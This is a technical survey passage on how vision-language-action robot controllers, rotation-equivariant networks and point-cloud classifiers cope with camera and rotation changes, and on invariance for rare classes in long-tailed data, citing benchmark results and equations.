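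In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a vision-language-action (VLA) model trained only with the original camera succeeded in 45.7% of attempts when the camera turned in place, 13.2% when it moved around the scene and 1.1% when it moved back. Moving the camera back mostly makes objects look smaller, down to about half their original size, and similar shrinking reduced the accuracy of the classifier ResNet-50 far less.

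The wrist camera explains much of the difference between the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, but it can be knocked out of place too. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) moved only the wrist camera, and the success rate of the model π0.5 on LIBERO's long tasks fell from 92.4% to 28.6%.

A year after LIBERO-Plus appeared, camera changes were still a weak point. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a model that succeeds in 87.8% of all variants but only 60.9% of those with a changed camera, 14.9 points below the best competing model. The method in *Cross-View Action Consistency* reaches 87.2% on camera changes, but it trains on demonstrations re-rendered from other viewpoints, which the official procedure doesn't allow.

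### Why a controller can suffer more than a classifier

A classifier can ignore where a cup is in the image, but a controller can't, because the position determines where the arm should go. If the cup appears further to the left, either the cup has moved or the camera has turned. The arm should change its motion only if the cup has moved. A controller trained with one fixed camera never has to distinguish these cases during training.

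Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, describe the problem in terms of two coordinate systems. Let Δp_c be the gripper's movement as measured from the camera (right, down and away from it), and Δp_b the same movement as measured from the robot's base. Then

Δp_b = R Δp_c,

where R is the camera's rotation relative to the base. With a single fixed camera, R never changes, so the network can build it into its weights. If the camera then moves 15 degrees around the robot, those weights send the arm in a direction that is 15 degrees off. A straight reach of 30 centimetres would end about 8 centimetres from the target. In Li and colleagues' simulation, a change of 15 degrees reduced π0's success rate from 65.3% to 6.3%.

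The controller receives new images as the arm moves, so it can correct some errors, but it computes those corrections from the same misleading viewpoint. In Heo and colleagues' tests on a real arm, the gripper typically got close to the object and then failed to grasp it.

Errors also accumulate over a task. If a task has five stages and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds 59% of the time. A missed grasp can leave the scene in a state that no demonstration contains. With the largest changes to the outside camera, π0.5 completed 14.6% of LIBERO's long tasks, compared with 48% to 69% of the tasks in the other three groups.

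### Three kinds of remedy

Developers can add more views to the training data, as *InfiNoVA* (Gottam, Rueckert and Dave, 2026) does. They can build camera geometry into the model, as in CamVLA (Li and colleagues) and *G³VLA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Or they can leave the model unchanged and correct the image at run time, as AnyCamVLA does.

| Method | Test | Without the method | With the method |
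|---|---|---|---|
| InfiNoVA | Real arm, random viewpoints | 7.5% | 40.5% |
| G³VLA | Simulation, eight new viewpoints | 80.6% | 87.0% |
| G³VLA | Real arm, three new viewpoints, moving a test tube | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| G³VLA | Real arm, three new viewpoints, pouring nuts | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| CamVLA | Simulation, angles between trained ones | 33.2% | 51.4% |
| CamVLA | Real arm, cameras moved by 15 degrees | 16.0% | 29.3% |
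| AnyCamVLA | Simulation, outside camera moved | 69.9% | 94.5% |

The rows can't be ranked against one another because the tasks, camera changes and baseline models differ. The baselines for G³VLA and CamVLA had already trained on several viewpoints, while the baseline for InfiNoVA had trained only on the original viewpoint.

### More views in the training data

Gottam and colleagues recorded 70 demonstrations of each of four tasks, using five cameras around a small SO-101 arm. Their program built a three-dimensional model of the scene at every moment by Gaussian splatting. This method represents surfaces as a cloud of small coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any side. The program then rendered up to 15 new views of each moment and combined them into up to 100 versions of each demonstration. Every version kept the original arm movements.

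Training on generated views works only if they show the same situation as the original picture. VISTA, an earlier method that creates a new view from a single picture, sometimes deleted a cube from the scene, or showed a second cube while the gripper was holding the first, so the recorded movements no longer matched the picture. Training on VISTA's pictures gave a success rate of 7.5% at random viewpoints, the same as training without extra views.

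Gottam and colleagues also tested whether the five real cameras were enough without the rendered views. On one task, moving a cube, the success rate at random viewpoints was 6% after training on one camera's images, 24% with all five cameras and 40% with the rendered views. Each model went through its training data the same number of times, so models with more recordings also got more training, which may explain part of the gain. Even 40% is far below the 76% that the single-camera model achieved at its own viewpoint.

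### Camera geometry inside the model

G³VLA gives the network the camera's calibration, meaning its focal length, image centre, position and orientation. For a point (x, y) in the image, the direction of the line of sight is

((x − c_x)/f_x, (y − c_y)/f_y),

where (c_x, c_y) is the image centre and f_x and f_y are the focal length in horizontal and vertical pixels. The method adds these directions to the network's description of each image patch. A later layer compares patches from different cameras, taking the cameras' positions and orientations into account. During training, the network also has to predict the distance to the surface at each pixel. This is called geometric supervision, and the correct answers come from the simulator or from another network that estimates depth.

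In the simulation test, Peng and colleagues trained π0 with and without these additions on 500 demonstrations spread over 16 viewpoints. π0 alone reached a success rate of 80.6% at the eight new viewpoints, so most of the success there didn't depend on the added geometry. The additions raised the success rate by 6.4 points at new viewpoints, compared with 3.0 points at trained ones.

The benefit depends on correct calibration. On standard LIBERO tasks, G³VLA scored 87.0% with the correct values and 86.6% with small errors, including up to a centimetre in position and a degree in rotation. With random values it scored 79.2%, below the 84.6% of ordinary π0. The method could therefore lower performance if someone bumps the camera and nobody recalibrates it. The evidence from real robots is limited, because each score at new viewpoints comes from only 12 trials, so a single trial can change it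 by eight points.

CamVLA doesn't need calibration at run time. One part of the network predicts the movement relative to the camera, Δp_c, and another uses the image to estimate R, the camera's rotation relative to the robot's base. The program multiplies Δp_c by R to get the movement relative to the base. It doesn't need the camera's position, which cancels out because a movement is the difference between two points.

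Li and colleagues tested CamVLA on a real Franka arm, after training with five cameras. With the cameras in their original positions, CamVLA raised π0's success rate from 63.3% to 79.0%, a gain of 15.7 points. The gain was slightly smaller, 13.3 points, when the camera was moved by 15 degrees, so CamVLA improved the controller overall but didn't slow its decline as the camera moved.

In simulation, with training viewpoints 15 degrees apart, replacing the estimated rotation with the true one raised success only from 51.4% to 52.3%, so errors in the estimate aren't the main reason for the remaining failures. The network still has to recognise the scene from an unfamiliar angle, much as a classifier has to recognise an object in an unusual pose. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) also replaces the robot's fixed coordinates with ones chosen from the image, and reaches 69.7% on the camera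 changes in LIBERO-Plus.

### Correcting the image at run time

AnyCamVLA leaves the controller unchanged. A separate network takes the current images and the positions of the current and original cameras, and draws the scene as the original camera would have shown it. Drawing two images takes about 37 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, quick enough for a controller that runs ten times a second.

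In simulation, Heo and colleagues also retrained π0.5 on images from many viewpoints. This raised its success rate with a moved camera from 69.9% to 87.2%, less than the 94.5% with redrawn images. On the long tasks, retraining gradually worsened performance at the original viewpoint. When they retrained on new views of only one task, performance on the other nine tasks got worse at new viewpoints.

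A robot controller can do worse with poorly redrawn images than with uncorrected ones. On the long tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 49.0% of attempts without any correction. Warping the image as if everything lay flat on the table, which works for traffic signs and runways, lowered the success rate to 31.7%. The drawing network lowered it to 33.2% when trained only on real scenes, but raised it to 88.6% after further training on simulated ones.

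In tests on a real Franka arm, Heo and colleagues replaced one of the two camera views with one from a different position and ran each of four tasks ten times. The controller did about as well with redrawn images as it did at its original viewpoint. The method requires knowing where the cameras are, and it can fail if the new viewpoint is far from the old one or if large parts of the scene are hidden.

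### Between the trained angles and beyond them

A new camera angle can lie between trained angles (interpolation) or outside their range (extrapolation). Interpolation lowers success only slightly if the trained angles are close together. In CamVLA's simulation, with training angles 15 degrees apart, π0 averaged 36.5% success at the better of the two neighbouring trained angles and 33.2% in between. With training angles 45 degrees apart, its success at new angles was only 16.8%. Fei and colleagues raised OpenVLA-OFT's score on camera changes from 55.6% to 92.8% by retraining it on more than 20,000 varied recordings. Their training angles were only five degrees from the test angles, so this result is weak evidence about extrapolation.

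Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, tested angles beyond the trained range. They used reinforcement learning, in which a simulated robot attempts the task repeatedly and training favours the actions that lead to success. The camera was rotated by 0 to 20 degrees in training, in steps of four degrees, and by up to 28 degrees in testing. Their method minimises

L_RL + α D(π(o), π(o′)) − β min(c, D(π(o), π(o″))).

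L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, π(o) is the model's probability distribution over actions for image o, and D measures how much two distributions differ. Image o′ shows the same moment from another camera angle, and o″ shows it with the target object moved. The second term penalises a change of action when only the camera has moved, and the third rewards a change of action when the object has moved, up to a limit c. The weights α and β set the strength of the two terms.

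| Camera angle | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the two added terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20° (trained) | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| 24° | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| 28° | 20.6% | 32.9% |

The added terms made no real difference within the trained range but helped beyond it, though success at 24 degrees was still little more than half the average for the trained angles. The only test angles within the range were the training angles themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure interpolation.

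*Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) tested models that predict future images as well as actions, with its main comparisons chosen in advance. When the camera moved around the scene, the paper's consistency training had no clear effect on success at angles between those used in training (85.1% with it, 86.3% without), but it raised success at angles beyond them by 12.2 points (95% confidence interval 7.4 to 17.0). In *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (2026), every controller did worse when the cameras were outside the range of positions used in training.

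Robots that navigate through buildings seem to lose less performance when the camera is moved. Sun, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *View Invariant Learning for Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments*, trained a simulated robot with camera heights within 40 centimetres of the standard and tilts within 20 degrees of it. They tested it with the camera 50 centimetres lower and tilted by 30 degrees. It succeeded on 47.5% of routes in unfamiliar buildings, compared with 50.2% for a robot whose training had included such views and 36.3% for one trained without their method. One likely reason for the smaller loss is that the task demands less precision, since stopping within three metres of the goal counts as success. The robot also has images and depth measurements from all directions.

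With a real TurtleBot's camera five centimetres below the lowest height used in training, the method raised the success rate from 28% to 44% in an office and from 20% to 48% in a lounge (25 runs in each).

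## Three-dimensional scans and two routes to rotation invariance

Depth cameras and lidars measure how far away things are, which an ordinary photograph doesn't record. A lidar does this by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Both sensors produce a point cloud, a list of the (x, y, z) coordinates of points on the visible surfaces. Robots and self-driving cars use point clouds to find and identify objects.

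A program can rotate a point cloud exactly by multiplying every point by the same 3 × 3 matrix, without the pixel blending and corner filling needed to rotate an image. But a scan contains only the surfaces that faced the sensor, so rotating it doesn't show what the sensor would have recorded from behind the object. A network that is invariant to rotation can therefore still fail when a new viewpoint hides different surfaces.

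Networks for point clouds ignore the order of the points, which carries no information. PointNet, an early design, runs the same small network on every point and keeps the largest value of each output, so the order of the points doesn't affect the result. Nothing in its design does the same for rotation. *Vector Neurons* (Deng, Litany and colleagues, 2021) compared networks on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer models of objects in 40 classes. One of them, DGCNN, also compares each point with its neighbours. After training on objects turned only about the vertical axis, it recognised 90.3% of test objects turned about that axis but only 33.8% of objects turned in any direction.

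Developers can build rotation invariance into the architecture, so that it holds whatever the weights are, or they can encourage it during training by penalising the network when rotation changes its output.

### One filter in four orientations

The easiest built-in design to understand is one for flat images. In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Cohen and Welling (2016) apply every filter in four orientations, a quarter turn apart, with the same weights each time. The table shows one filter of two by two pixels. Its response to an image patch is the sum of the four filter values, each multiplied by the pixel value beneath it. The example patch has 3, 5 in its top row and 0, 1 in its bottom row. After a quarter turn anticlockwise, the rows are 5, 1 and 3, 0.

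| | Original filter | Turned 90° | Turned 180° | Turned 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row of filter | 1, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom row of filter | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Response to the patch | 13 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Response to the turned patch | 7 | 13 | 6 | 1 |

An ordinary convolution uses only the original filter, so its response falls from 13 to 7 when the patch turns. With all four orientations, the same four numbers come back, each one column further to the right. The list of responses is therefore equivariant, and its maximum, 13, is invariant. For a whole image f and a filter ψ, the response at position t in orientation r is

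Σ f(y) ψ(r⁻¹(y − t)), summed over all pixels y.

Filters in later layers have separate weights for each of the four orientations in the previous layer. To turn such a filter, the program rotates each set of weights and moves it to the next orientation. This keeps the whole network equivariant, and taking the maximum over orientations at the end makes the output invariant.

Cohen and Welling tested the design on randomly rotated handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 5.03% of them. A network that took the maximum over orientations after every layer misclassified 3.21%, and one that did so only at the end misclassified 2.28%, with about the same number of weights. Taking the maximum early discards useful information. If a layer detects two strokes but not their directions, later layers can't distinguish parallel strokes from strokes that meet at a right angle.

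The design also helped on CIFAR-10, where objects are usually upright. A version that also included mirror images reduced the error of a 44-layer residual network from 9.45% to 6.46% without data augmentation, and from 5.61% to 4.94% with it. A likely reason is that edges and textures occur in every direction even when whole objects don't.

The guarantee covers only quarter turns, although *Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs* (2017) extends the idea to more orientations. The evidence for smaller angles is mixed. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) found that rotating CIFAR-10 images by up to 10 degrees fooled an ordinary residual network 77.9% of the time and its equivariant counterpart 52.1% of the time. Both rates are surprisingly high, since Engstrom and colleagues' standard network still classified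 61% of images correctly under random settings from a wider range. The ordinary network was also rarely wrong about birds, which could mean it labelled most altered pictures as birds. On MNIST, combined rotations and shifts fooled an ordinary network 6.2% of the time, Cohen and Welling's design 3.4% and H-Net, another equivariant design, 20.5%.

### Distances, angles and vectors

Three-dimensional objects have far more possible orientations to cover, so designers of point-cloud networks often start from quantities that rotation doesn't change. Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2019) introduced RIConv in *Rotation Invariant Convolutions for 3D Point Clouds Deep Learning*. RIConv discards the raw coordinates. It takes a reference point p, finds its nearest neighbours and calculates their centre m, then describes each neighbour by its distances to p and m and by two angles measured from the line between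 p and m.

Suppose p is at (0, 0, 0), m at (3, 0, 0) and a neighbour at (3, 4, 0). The neighbour is 5 units from p and 4 from m, and the angles at p and m are about 53 and 90 degrees. A quarter turn about the vertical axis moves m to (0, 3, 0) and the neighbour to (−4, 3, 0), but leaves these four numbers unchanged. The numbers would also be the same for a neighbour at (3, 0, 4), or anywhere else on the same circle around the line from p to m, so RIConv loses this detail about position in gaining rotation invariance.

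*RIConv++* (Zhang, Hua and Yeung, 2022) recovers some of that detail by adding angles between successive neighbours. It also replaces the line from p to m with a more stable axis, the direction in which the nearby points spread out least. On a flat surface, this axis is perpendicular to the surface. The method uses this single axis rather than a full set of three because the two that lie along a flat surface are ambiguous and can flip.

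Deng and colleagues keep the directions instead. An ordinary network passes lists of single numbers from layer to layer, while theirs passes lists of three-dimensional vectors. If V is such a list, with one vector per row, W the layer's weights and R a rotation, then

W(VR) = (WV)R.

For example, a layer might output twice one vector minus another. Rotating both vectors and then combining them gives the same vector as combining them and then rotating the result.

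Most networks also set negative numbers to zero between layers. Doing this to each coordinate separately would tie the result to the coordinate axes. Their network instead computes a direction from the data, which turns with the object, and removes any part of a vector that points the opposite way. To get an invariant answer at the end, it multiplies two lists of vectors, V and T, that have turned together:

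(VR)(TR)ᵀ = VRRᵀTᵀ = VTᵀ.

The rotation cancels because R times its transpose Rᵀ is the identity. This leaves dot products, which depend only on the vectors' lengths and the angles between them.

The table gives accuracy on ModelNet40 from Deng and colleagues' comparison. VN marks the vector versions of the two standard networks.

| Network | Trained and tested on vertical-axis turns | Trained on vertical-axis turns, tested on any rotation | Trained and tested on any rotation |
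|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 85.9% | 19.6% | 74.7% |
| VN-PointNet | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.2% |
| DGCNN | 90.3% | 33.8% | 88.6% |
| VN-DGCNN | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.2% |
| RIConv | 86.5% | 86.4% | 86.4% |

The designs with built-in rotation invariance score nearly the same in every column. On objects turned only about the vertical axis, the vector design lowered PointNet's accuracy by 8.4 points but DGCNN's by only 0.8. Most of the vector design's advantage over standard DGCNN disappears when standard DGCNN is trained on all rotations.

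### Turning the input to a standard pose

Canonicalisation is a third built-in method, and it leaves the main network unchanged. A separate step estimates the object's rotation and undoes it, so that the main network always receives the object in a standard pose. Write c(x) for the estimated rotation of input x. The network f then computes

f(c(x)⁻¹x).

If the object rotates by R, a correct estimate rotates with it, so c(Rx) = Rc(x). The main network then receives c(x)⁻¹R⁻¹Rx = c(x)⁻¹x, the same input as before the rotation. If the output should rotate with the object, the program also applies c(x) to the output, as *CP$^2$* (2025) describes.

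*Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) estimates the pose in a separate module that developers can place in front of any existing network. This is useful for large models because, according to *SAVLA* (2026), a paper on robot controllers, using equivariant layers throughout a pretrained network with billions of weights is impractical. However, any error in the estimated pose directly affects the prediction. *SAVLA* therefore combines the two methods. It turns the image to a standard pose for the large pretrained network and uses equivariant layers only in the part that produces the robot's movements.

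Some of those errors are unavoidable. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) proves that no continuous rule can assign a standard pose to every set of points, under rotations and reflections, if there are more points than dimensions. Under any rule, then, a tiny change to some sets of points will abruptly change their standard pose. For example, suppose a rule lays the longer side of a rectangle horizontally. If a measurement error changes a rectangle of 101 by 100 millimetres into one of 99 by 100, the standard pose turns by 90 degrees.

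### Asking for invariance in training

The alternative is to leave the architecture alone and change the loss. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2027), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, a benchmark released in November 2026 ahead of its formal publication, compare this with built-in invariance. For each training object x with label y, they make three altered copies. One has a random rotation, one has random noise added to the points' positions, and one lacks the points that a camera in a random direction wouldn't see. Training then minimises

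CE(f(x), y) + λ Σ [1 − cos(z(x), z(T(x)))].

CE is the ordinary classification loss, and the sum runs over the three altered copies T(x). The embedding z is the list of numbers the network computes just before choosing a class. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the embeddings are (1, 0) for the object and (0.8, 0.6) for its rotated copy, the similarity is 0.8 and the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. With the weight λ = 0.5 that Chowdhury and colleagues use, this copy adds 0.1 to the loss.

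A network could make the penalty zero by giving every object the same embedding, which would make classification impossible. The classification loss normally prevents this, but not if λ is too large. At λ = 2, PointNet++, a successor to PointNet, classified only 47.3% of unaltered objects correctly, compared with 82.0% at λ = 0.5. PointNet and RIConv still trained normally at λ = 2.

### Ten architectures under rotation and noise

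Chowdhury and colleagues first tested ten architectures without the added penalty, on five datasets. ModelNet40 and ShapeNet contain computer models, and the others contain scans of products (ABO), indoor objects (ScanObjectNN) and buildings (S3DIS). They measured drift, which is how much the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the altered and unaltered object falls as the alteration becomes more severe. Rotation increased from 80 to 120 degrees, and the standard deviation of the noise increased from 0.005 to 0.05, with each object scaled to fit a sphere of radius 1. The table gives the drift on ModelNet40, with rotation about the vertical axis.

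| Network | Invariance to rotation | Drift under rotation | Drift under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | None built in | 0.259 | 0.143 |
| PointNet++ | None built in | 0.066 | 0.454 |
| DGCNN | None built in | 0.169 | 0.105 |
| PointMLP | None built in | 0.023 | 0.264 |
| PointTransformer | None built in | 0.092 | 0.149 |
| RIConv | Distances and angles | 0.000 | 0.447 |
| RIConv++ | Distances and angles | 0.000 | 0.537 |
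| RISurConv | Distances and angles | 0.002 | 0.529 |
| VN-PointNet | Vectors | 0.000 | 0.332 |
| VN-DGCNN | Vectors | 0.000 | 0.154 |

The designs with built-in rotation invariance had almost no drift under rotation. But the three that use distances and angles were among the least robust to noise on all of the five datasets except S3DIS. At the highest noise level on ModelNet40, RIConv++ classified 30.3% of objects correctly, compared with 84.7% for DGCNN.

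One reason is that these designs rely on axes calculated from a few neighbouring points. If 1,024 points cover a sphere of radius 1, neighbours are about 0.11 apart, so noise of 0.05 moves points by nearly half that distance and can tilt the axes considerably. Canonicalisation had a similar weakness. When Chowdhury and colleagues turned each object to the main axes of its own point cloud, the five standard networks' average accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.7% on clean objects and from 68.3% to 52.7% at the highest noise level. They didn't retrain the networks on the turned objects, and doing so would probably have reduced the drop in accuracy.

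Architecture also affects noise drift, independently of invariance. PointNet++ has no built-in invariance, yet it had the highest noise drift of all ten networks on ScanObjectNN and S3DIS. The vector networks allow a fairer test of invariance, because each has a standard counterpart with the same overall design. The vector version had more noise drift in nine of the ten comparisons (two designs on five datasets), all except PointNet on S3DIS. This supports the view that built-in invariance reduces robustness to noise.

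Drift is an imperfect measure of rotation robustness, because an embedding that has already changed completely at 80 degrees can change little more at 120. PointNet even had negative drift for sideways tilts. Accuracy is easier to interpret, and it ranked the networks similarly on ModelNet40.

### What invariance training changed

Chowdhury and colleagues then retrained all ten architectures with the added penalty and tested them on ModelNet40-C, a separately designed set of 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The table shows accuracy before and after retraining.

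| Network | Clean, before | Clean, after | Corrupted, before | Corrupted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.9% | 93.5% | 66.3% | 76.6% |
| PointNet++ | 89.0% | 89.3% | 75.6% | 80.1% |
| DGCNN | 93.4% | 94.1% | 80.6% | 78.8% |
| PointMLP | 92.3% | 94.3% | 76.2% | 82.3% |
| PointTransformer | 93.1% | 93.5% | 77.8% | 77.2% |
| RIConv | 91.0% | 91.7% | 73.2% | 80.7% |
| RIConv++ | 90.1% | 93.8% | 77.5% | 82.3% |
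| RISurConv | 89.2% | 75.3% | 69.1% | 60.9% |
| VN-PointNet | 87.7% | 88.3% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| VN-DGCNN | 87.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 60.6% |

PointMLP, the best standard network, and RIConv++, the best invariant one, tied at 82.3% accuracy on corrupted objects. RIConv++'s accuracy at the highest noise level rose from 30.3% to 83.0%, so most of its weakness to noise was not inherent in its design. The vector networks gained nothing on corrupted objects.

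The table reports only one training run per network, so the tie at the top is uncertain. Over three runs with different random starting points, PointMLP averaged 79.8%, RIConv++ 82.1%, and PointNet++, the best standard network, 82.3%. On a second set of ten classes, RIConv++ scored 75.1% and PointNet++ 61.1% after the same training. That check used a single run and left out PointMLP, but it suggests that the tie may depend on the choice of classes.

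RISurConv's accuracy on clean objects fell from 89.2% to 75.3%, and it also dropped sharply in the other two runs. Raising λ gradually from zero over the first ten epochs (passes through the training data) prevented the drop. The same schedule helped five of the eight architectures in that experiment and harmed three. DGCNN's loss of 1.8 points on corrupted objects is less certain, because the loss averaged only one point over three runs, which is within the variation between runs.

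The gains were concentrated in two corruptions that remove parts of the surface, as one of the three training alterations does. Average accuracy rose by 13.4 points on simulated lidar scans and by 10.5 points on objects with hidden parts. Stray background points, which no training alteration resembled, remained the hardest corruption, and accuracy on them fell from 29.9% to 28.5%. Accuracy on most other corruptions not used in training changed by a point or two. The main exception was impulse noise, where accuracy rose by 5.8 points, although only six of the ten architectures improved.

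To test whether the penalty itself was responsible, Chowdhury and colleagues trained the networks on the same kinds of altered copies with the classification loss alone. The gains on lidar scans and hidden parts were slightly larger, at 17.0 and 12.3 points, but accuracy on rotated, sheared and distorted objects fell by five to six points. Average accuracy on all corruptions stayed at 72.1% with the altered copies alone and rose to 74.0% with the penalty. The penalty therefore mainly reduced the losses that the altered copies caused on other corruptions.

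### How much exactness is worth

Chowdhury and colleagues also trained the five standard networks on a wider range of rotations, still using the penalty, and tested them every 10 degrees about four axes. RIConv++ scored between 90.7% and 94.7% at every angle. PointMLP trailed it by 3.7 points on average and 6.7 at worst, and PointNet++ trailed it by 10.4 points on average. These gaps were about as large for upright objects as for rotated ones, because training on so many rotations lowered accuracy in general. DGCNN's accuracy on clean objects, for example, fell from 95.0% to 84.7%.

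The standard networks did as well at angles between the steps of the wider augmentation as at the steps themselves. Chowdhury and colleagues take this as evidence of interpolation, but the rotated copies used in the penalty already covered every angle.

The benchmark has other limits. It uses ten classes from each dataset, or seven from S3DIS, and leaves out bottles, vases, cones and other objects that look the same when turned about their axis. Its scores can't be compared with published ModelNet40-C results, which cover all 40 classes. The corruption tests used only computer models, not real scans. RIConv, RIConv++ and RISurConv share a lead author and a basic design, so other networks built on distances and angles may not share their sensitivity to noise.

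### When orientation is part of the label

Full rotation invariance is wrong when turning an object changes its correct label. A fully invariant network must give a printed 6 and a printed 9 the same answer, because half a turn changes one into the other. Handwritten 6s and 9s can differ in other ways. Cohen and Welling's best network pools over all four orientations, so it can't use the position of the loop to tell them apart. Because 6s and 9s make up about a fifth of the test set, guessing between them would get about 10% of all digits wrong. The network's error was 2.28%, so it must have used other differences, such as straighter stems on the 9s. A sign with an arrow pointing left has no such differences from one with an arrow pointing right, since half a turn makes them identical.

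Orientation can help a network classify an image even when rotating the image doesn't change its label. *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (2023) trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees and then of up to 180 degrees. The wider range raised accuracy on rotated images from 44.9% to 81.0% but lowered it on upright images from 91.0% to 84.6%. Learned canonicalisation gave 82.9% on rotated images and 83.1% on upright ones. If nearly all images are upright, either method would lower the network's average accuracy.

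Vehicles on a road turn mainly about the vertical axis. For rotations about that axis, Deng and colleagues found DGCNN slightly more accurate than its vector version. Full rotation invariance would help a network recognize an overturned car but would discard the information that the car was upside down. An equivariant network keeps that information until its final pooling step.

Full invariance suits images with no right way up, such as microscope slides of tissue. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) applies Cohen and Welling's layers to these slides. It pools over orientations at the end for classification, but keeps the output equivariant for segmentation, so that the marked region rotates with the slide.

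Aerial photographs have no natural orientation either, but training on rotated copies can help only a little. Yan, Guo and Zhou (2026), in *Component Pooling Trained Across Orientations for Few-Shot Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, tested networks that had to choose among five new kinds of scene after seeing one labelled example of each. Training on quarter turns raised accuracy from 69.2% to 70.3%. Better robustness to rotation doesn't explain this gain, because rotating images by quarter turns had lowered the original network's accuracy by only 0.09 points. Yan and colleagues also tried penalising the network when rotating an image changed which parts of the scene it emphasised, but adding this penalty to their full method lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 71.4%.

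## Rare classes that do not inherit invariance from common ones

The rotated copies and rendered viewpoints described so far covered every class, but most collections of photographs are less even. In a long-tailed dataset, a few common classes have most of the images and many rare classes have only a handful each. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) explains that common classes supply more of the training images and so cause more of the weight updates, which biases the network towards them.

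Zhou and colleagues found that the invariance a network learns from common classes mostly doesn't carry over to rare ones. For example, a network that has seen thousands of cars from every side may still fail to recognise a turned snowplough if it has seen only five snowploughs.

### One fixed change per image

The experiments used three modified versions of Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. The first version rotates every image by a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees, the second replaces the black background with a random shade of grey, and the third thickens or thins the strokes.

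Each training image received one random change, which stayed the same throughout training, so a class with five images appeared at only five angles. Data augmentation would have rotated each image differently every time, and the same five images would have appeared at hundreds of angles.

Zhou and colleagues then removed images so that class sizes fell steeply from the largest to the smallest. The second-largest class had about a quarter as many images as the largest, and the third about a ninth. Of the 7,864 training images, 4,828 belonged to the largest class and 5 to the smallest. Some characters are easier to recognise than others, so they repeated this with 30 random orderings of the classes by size and trained separate networks on each.

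To measure invariance, they compared the network's probabilities for a test image x with those for a transformed copy x′. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two predictions is

D = Σ P(j | x) ln [P(j | x) / P(j | x′)], summed over all classes j.

The expected KL divergence is the average of D over images and random transformations. It is zero if the network is fully invariant, and it grows as the predictions move apart. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives them 90% and 10% for the original image but 60% and 40% for the rotated one. Then

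D = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226.

The top class is the same in both cases, but the divergence still reflects the lost confidence. If the rotation had reversed the probabilities to 10% and 90%, D would be 1.76. The measure does not use the correct label, so a network that gave every image the same probabilities would get zero, the best possible score.

### Repetition doesn't replace variety

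For all three kinds of change, the expected KL divergence rose as the classes got smaller. The networks were much less invariant on rare characters than on common ones. A second, simpler architecture gave the same result.

Zhou and colleagues also tried class-balanced resampling, which draws training images so that every class appears equally often. With 49 classes and 7,864 draws per pass, each image in a five-image class comes up about 32 times per pass instead of once. They switched to resampling after 30 of the 50 passes. It made the networks more invariant at any given class size, but a large gap between common and rare classes remained. Resampling repeats the same five images at the same five angles, so it adds no new rotations.

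Small classes had fewer rotations and fewer handwriting samples, and either could have caused the gap. A control experiment therefore started every class with five original images and gave the larger classes more transformed copies of them. The trend was the same, so Zhou and colleagues attribute it largely to the variety of transformations. The larger classes still had more training images in total, so the control doesn't fully separate variety from the amount of training. The resampling result supports their explanation, because more training on the same few images didn't close the gap.

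### Why the invariance stays with its class

Zhou and colleagues left the cause open. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, offer an explanation based on a simplified theory of neural networks. If the layers are infinitely wide, a trained network's output for a new image x is a weighted sum of the training labels,

f(x) = Σ cᵢ(x) yᵢ,

where yᵢ is the label of training image i. The weight cᵢ(x) depends only on how similar the images are to one another, by a measure that the architecture fixes in advance.

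Suppose the training set contains every digit at eight angles, except that upright 5s are missing. The network has to classify an upright 5 by its similarity to other images, such as 5s turned by 45 degrees and upright digits of other classes. The sum of these similarities does not reflect the fact that the other digits keep their labels when they are rotated. An upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

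The theory predicts success when the classes look very different from each other, or when the training angles are so close together that the missing view has near neighbours in its own class. Perin and Deny ran this test on ordinary networks of three designs, including a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The networks were far less accurate on the missing upright digits than on the other test images. Training for more than 1,000 passes didn't help, but using more angles did.

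An architecture with built-in invariance avoids the problem. When Perin and Deny used circular shifts instead of rotations, a convolutional network that averaged its responses over the whole image made no error on missing positions. Its similarity measure treats all shifted copies of an image as identical, including those at the missing positions.

The theory assumes that the similarity measure stays fixed during training, but in real networks it can change. Perin and Deny also don't rule out that larger networks or other datasets would give better results.

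### Cases where invariance spreads

Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, found that some invariance does spread between objects. They trained networks to tell 50 aeroplanes apart, using 4,000 rendered pictures of each. Between 10 and 40 planes appeared in all orientations, and the rest appeared only in a narrow range of orientations, for example with the nose pointing down.

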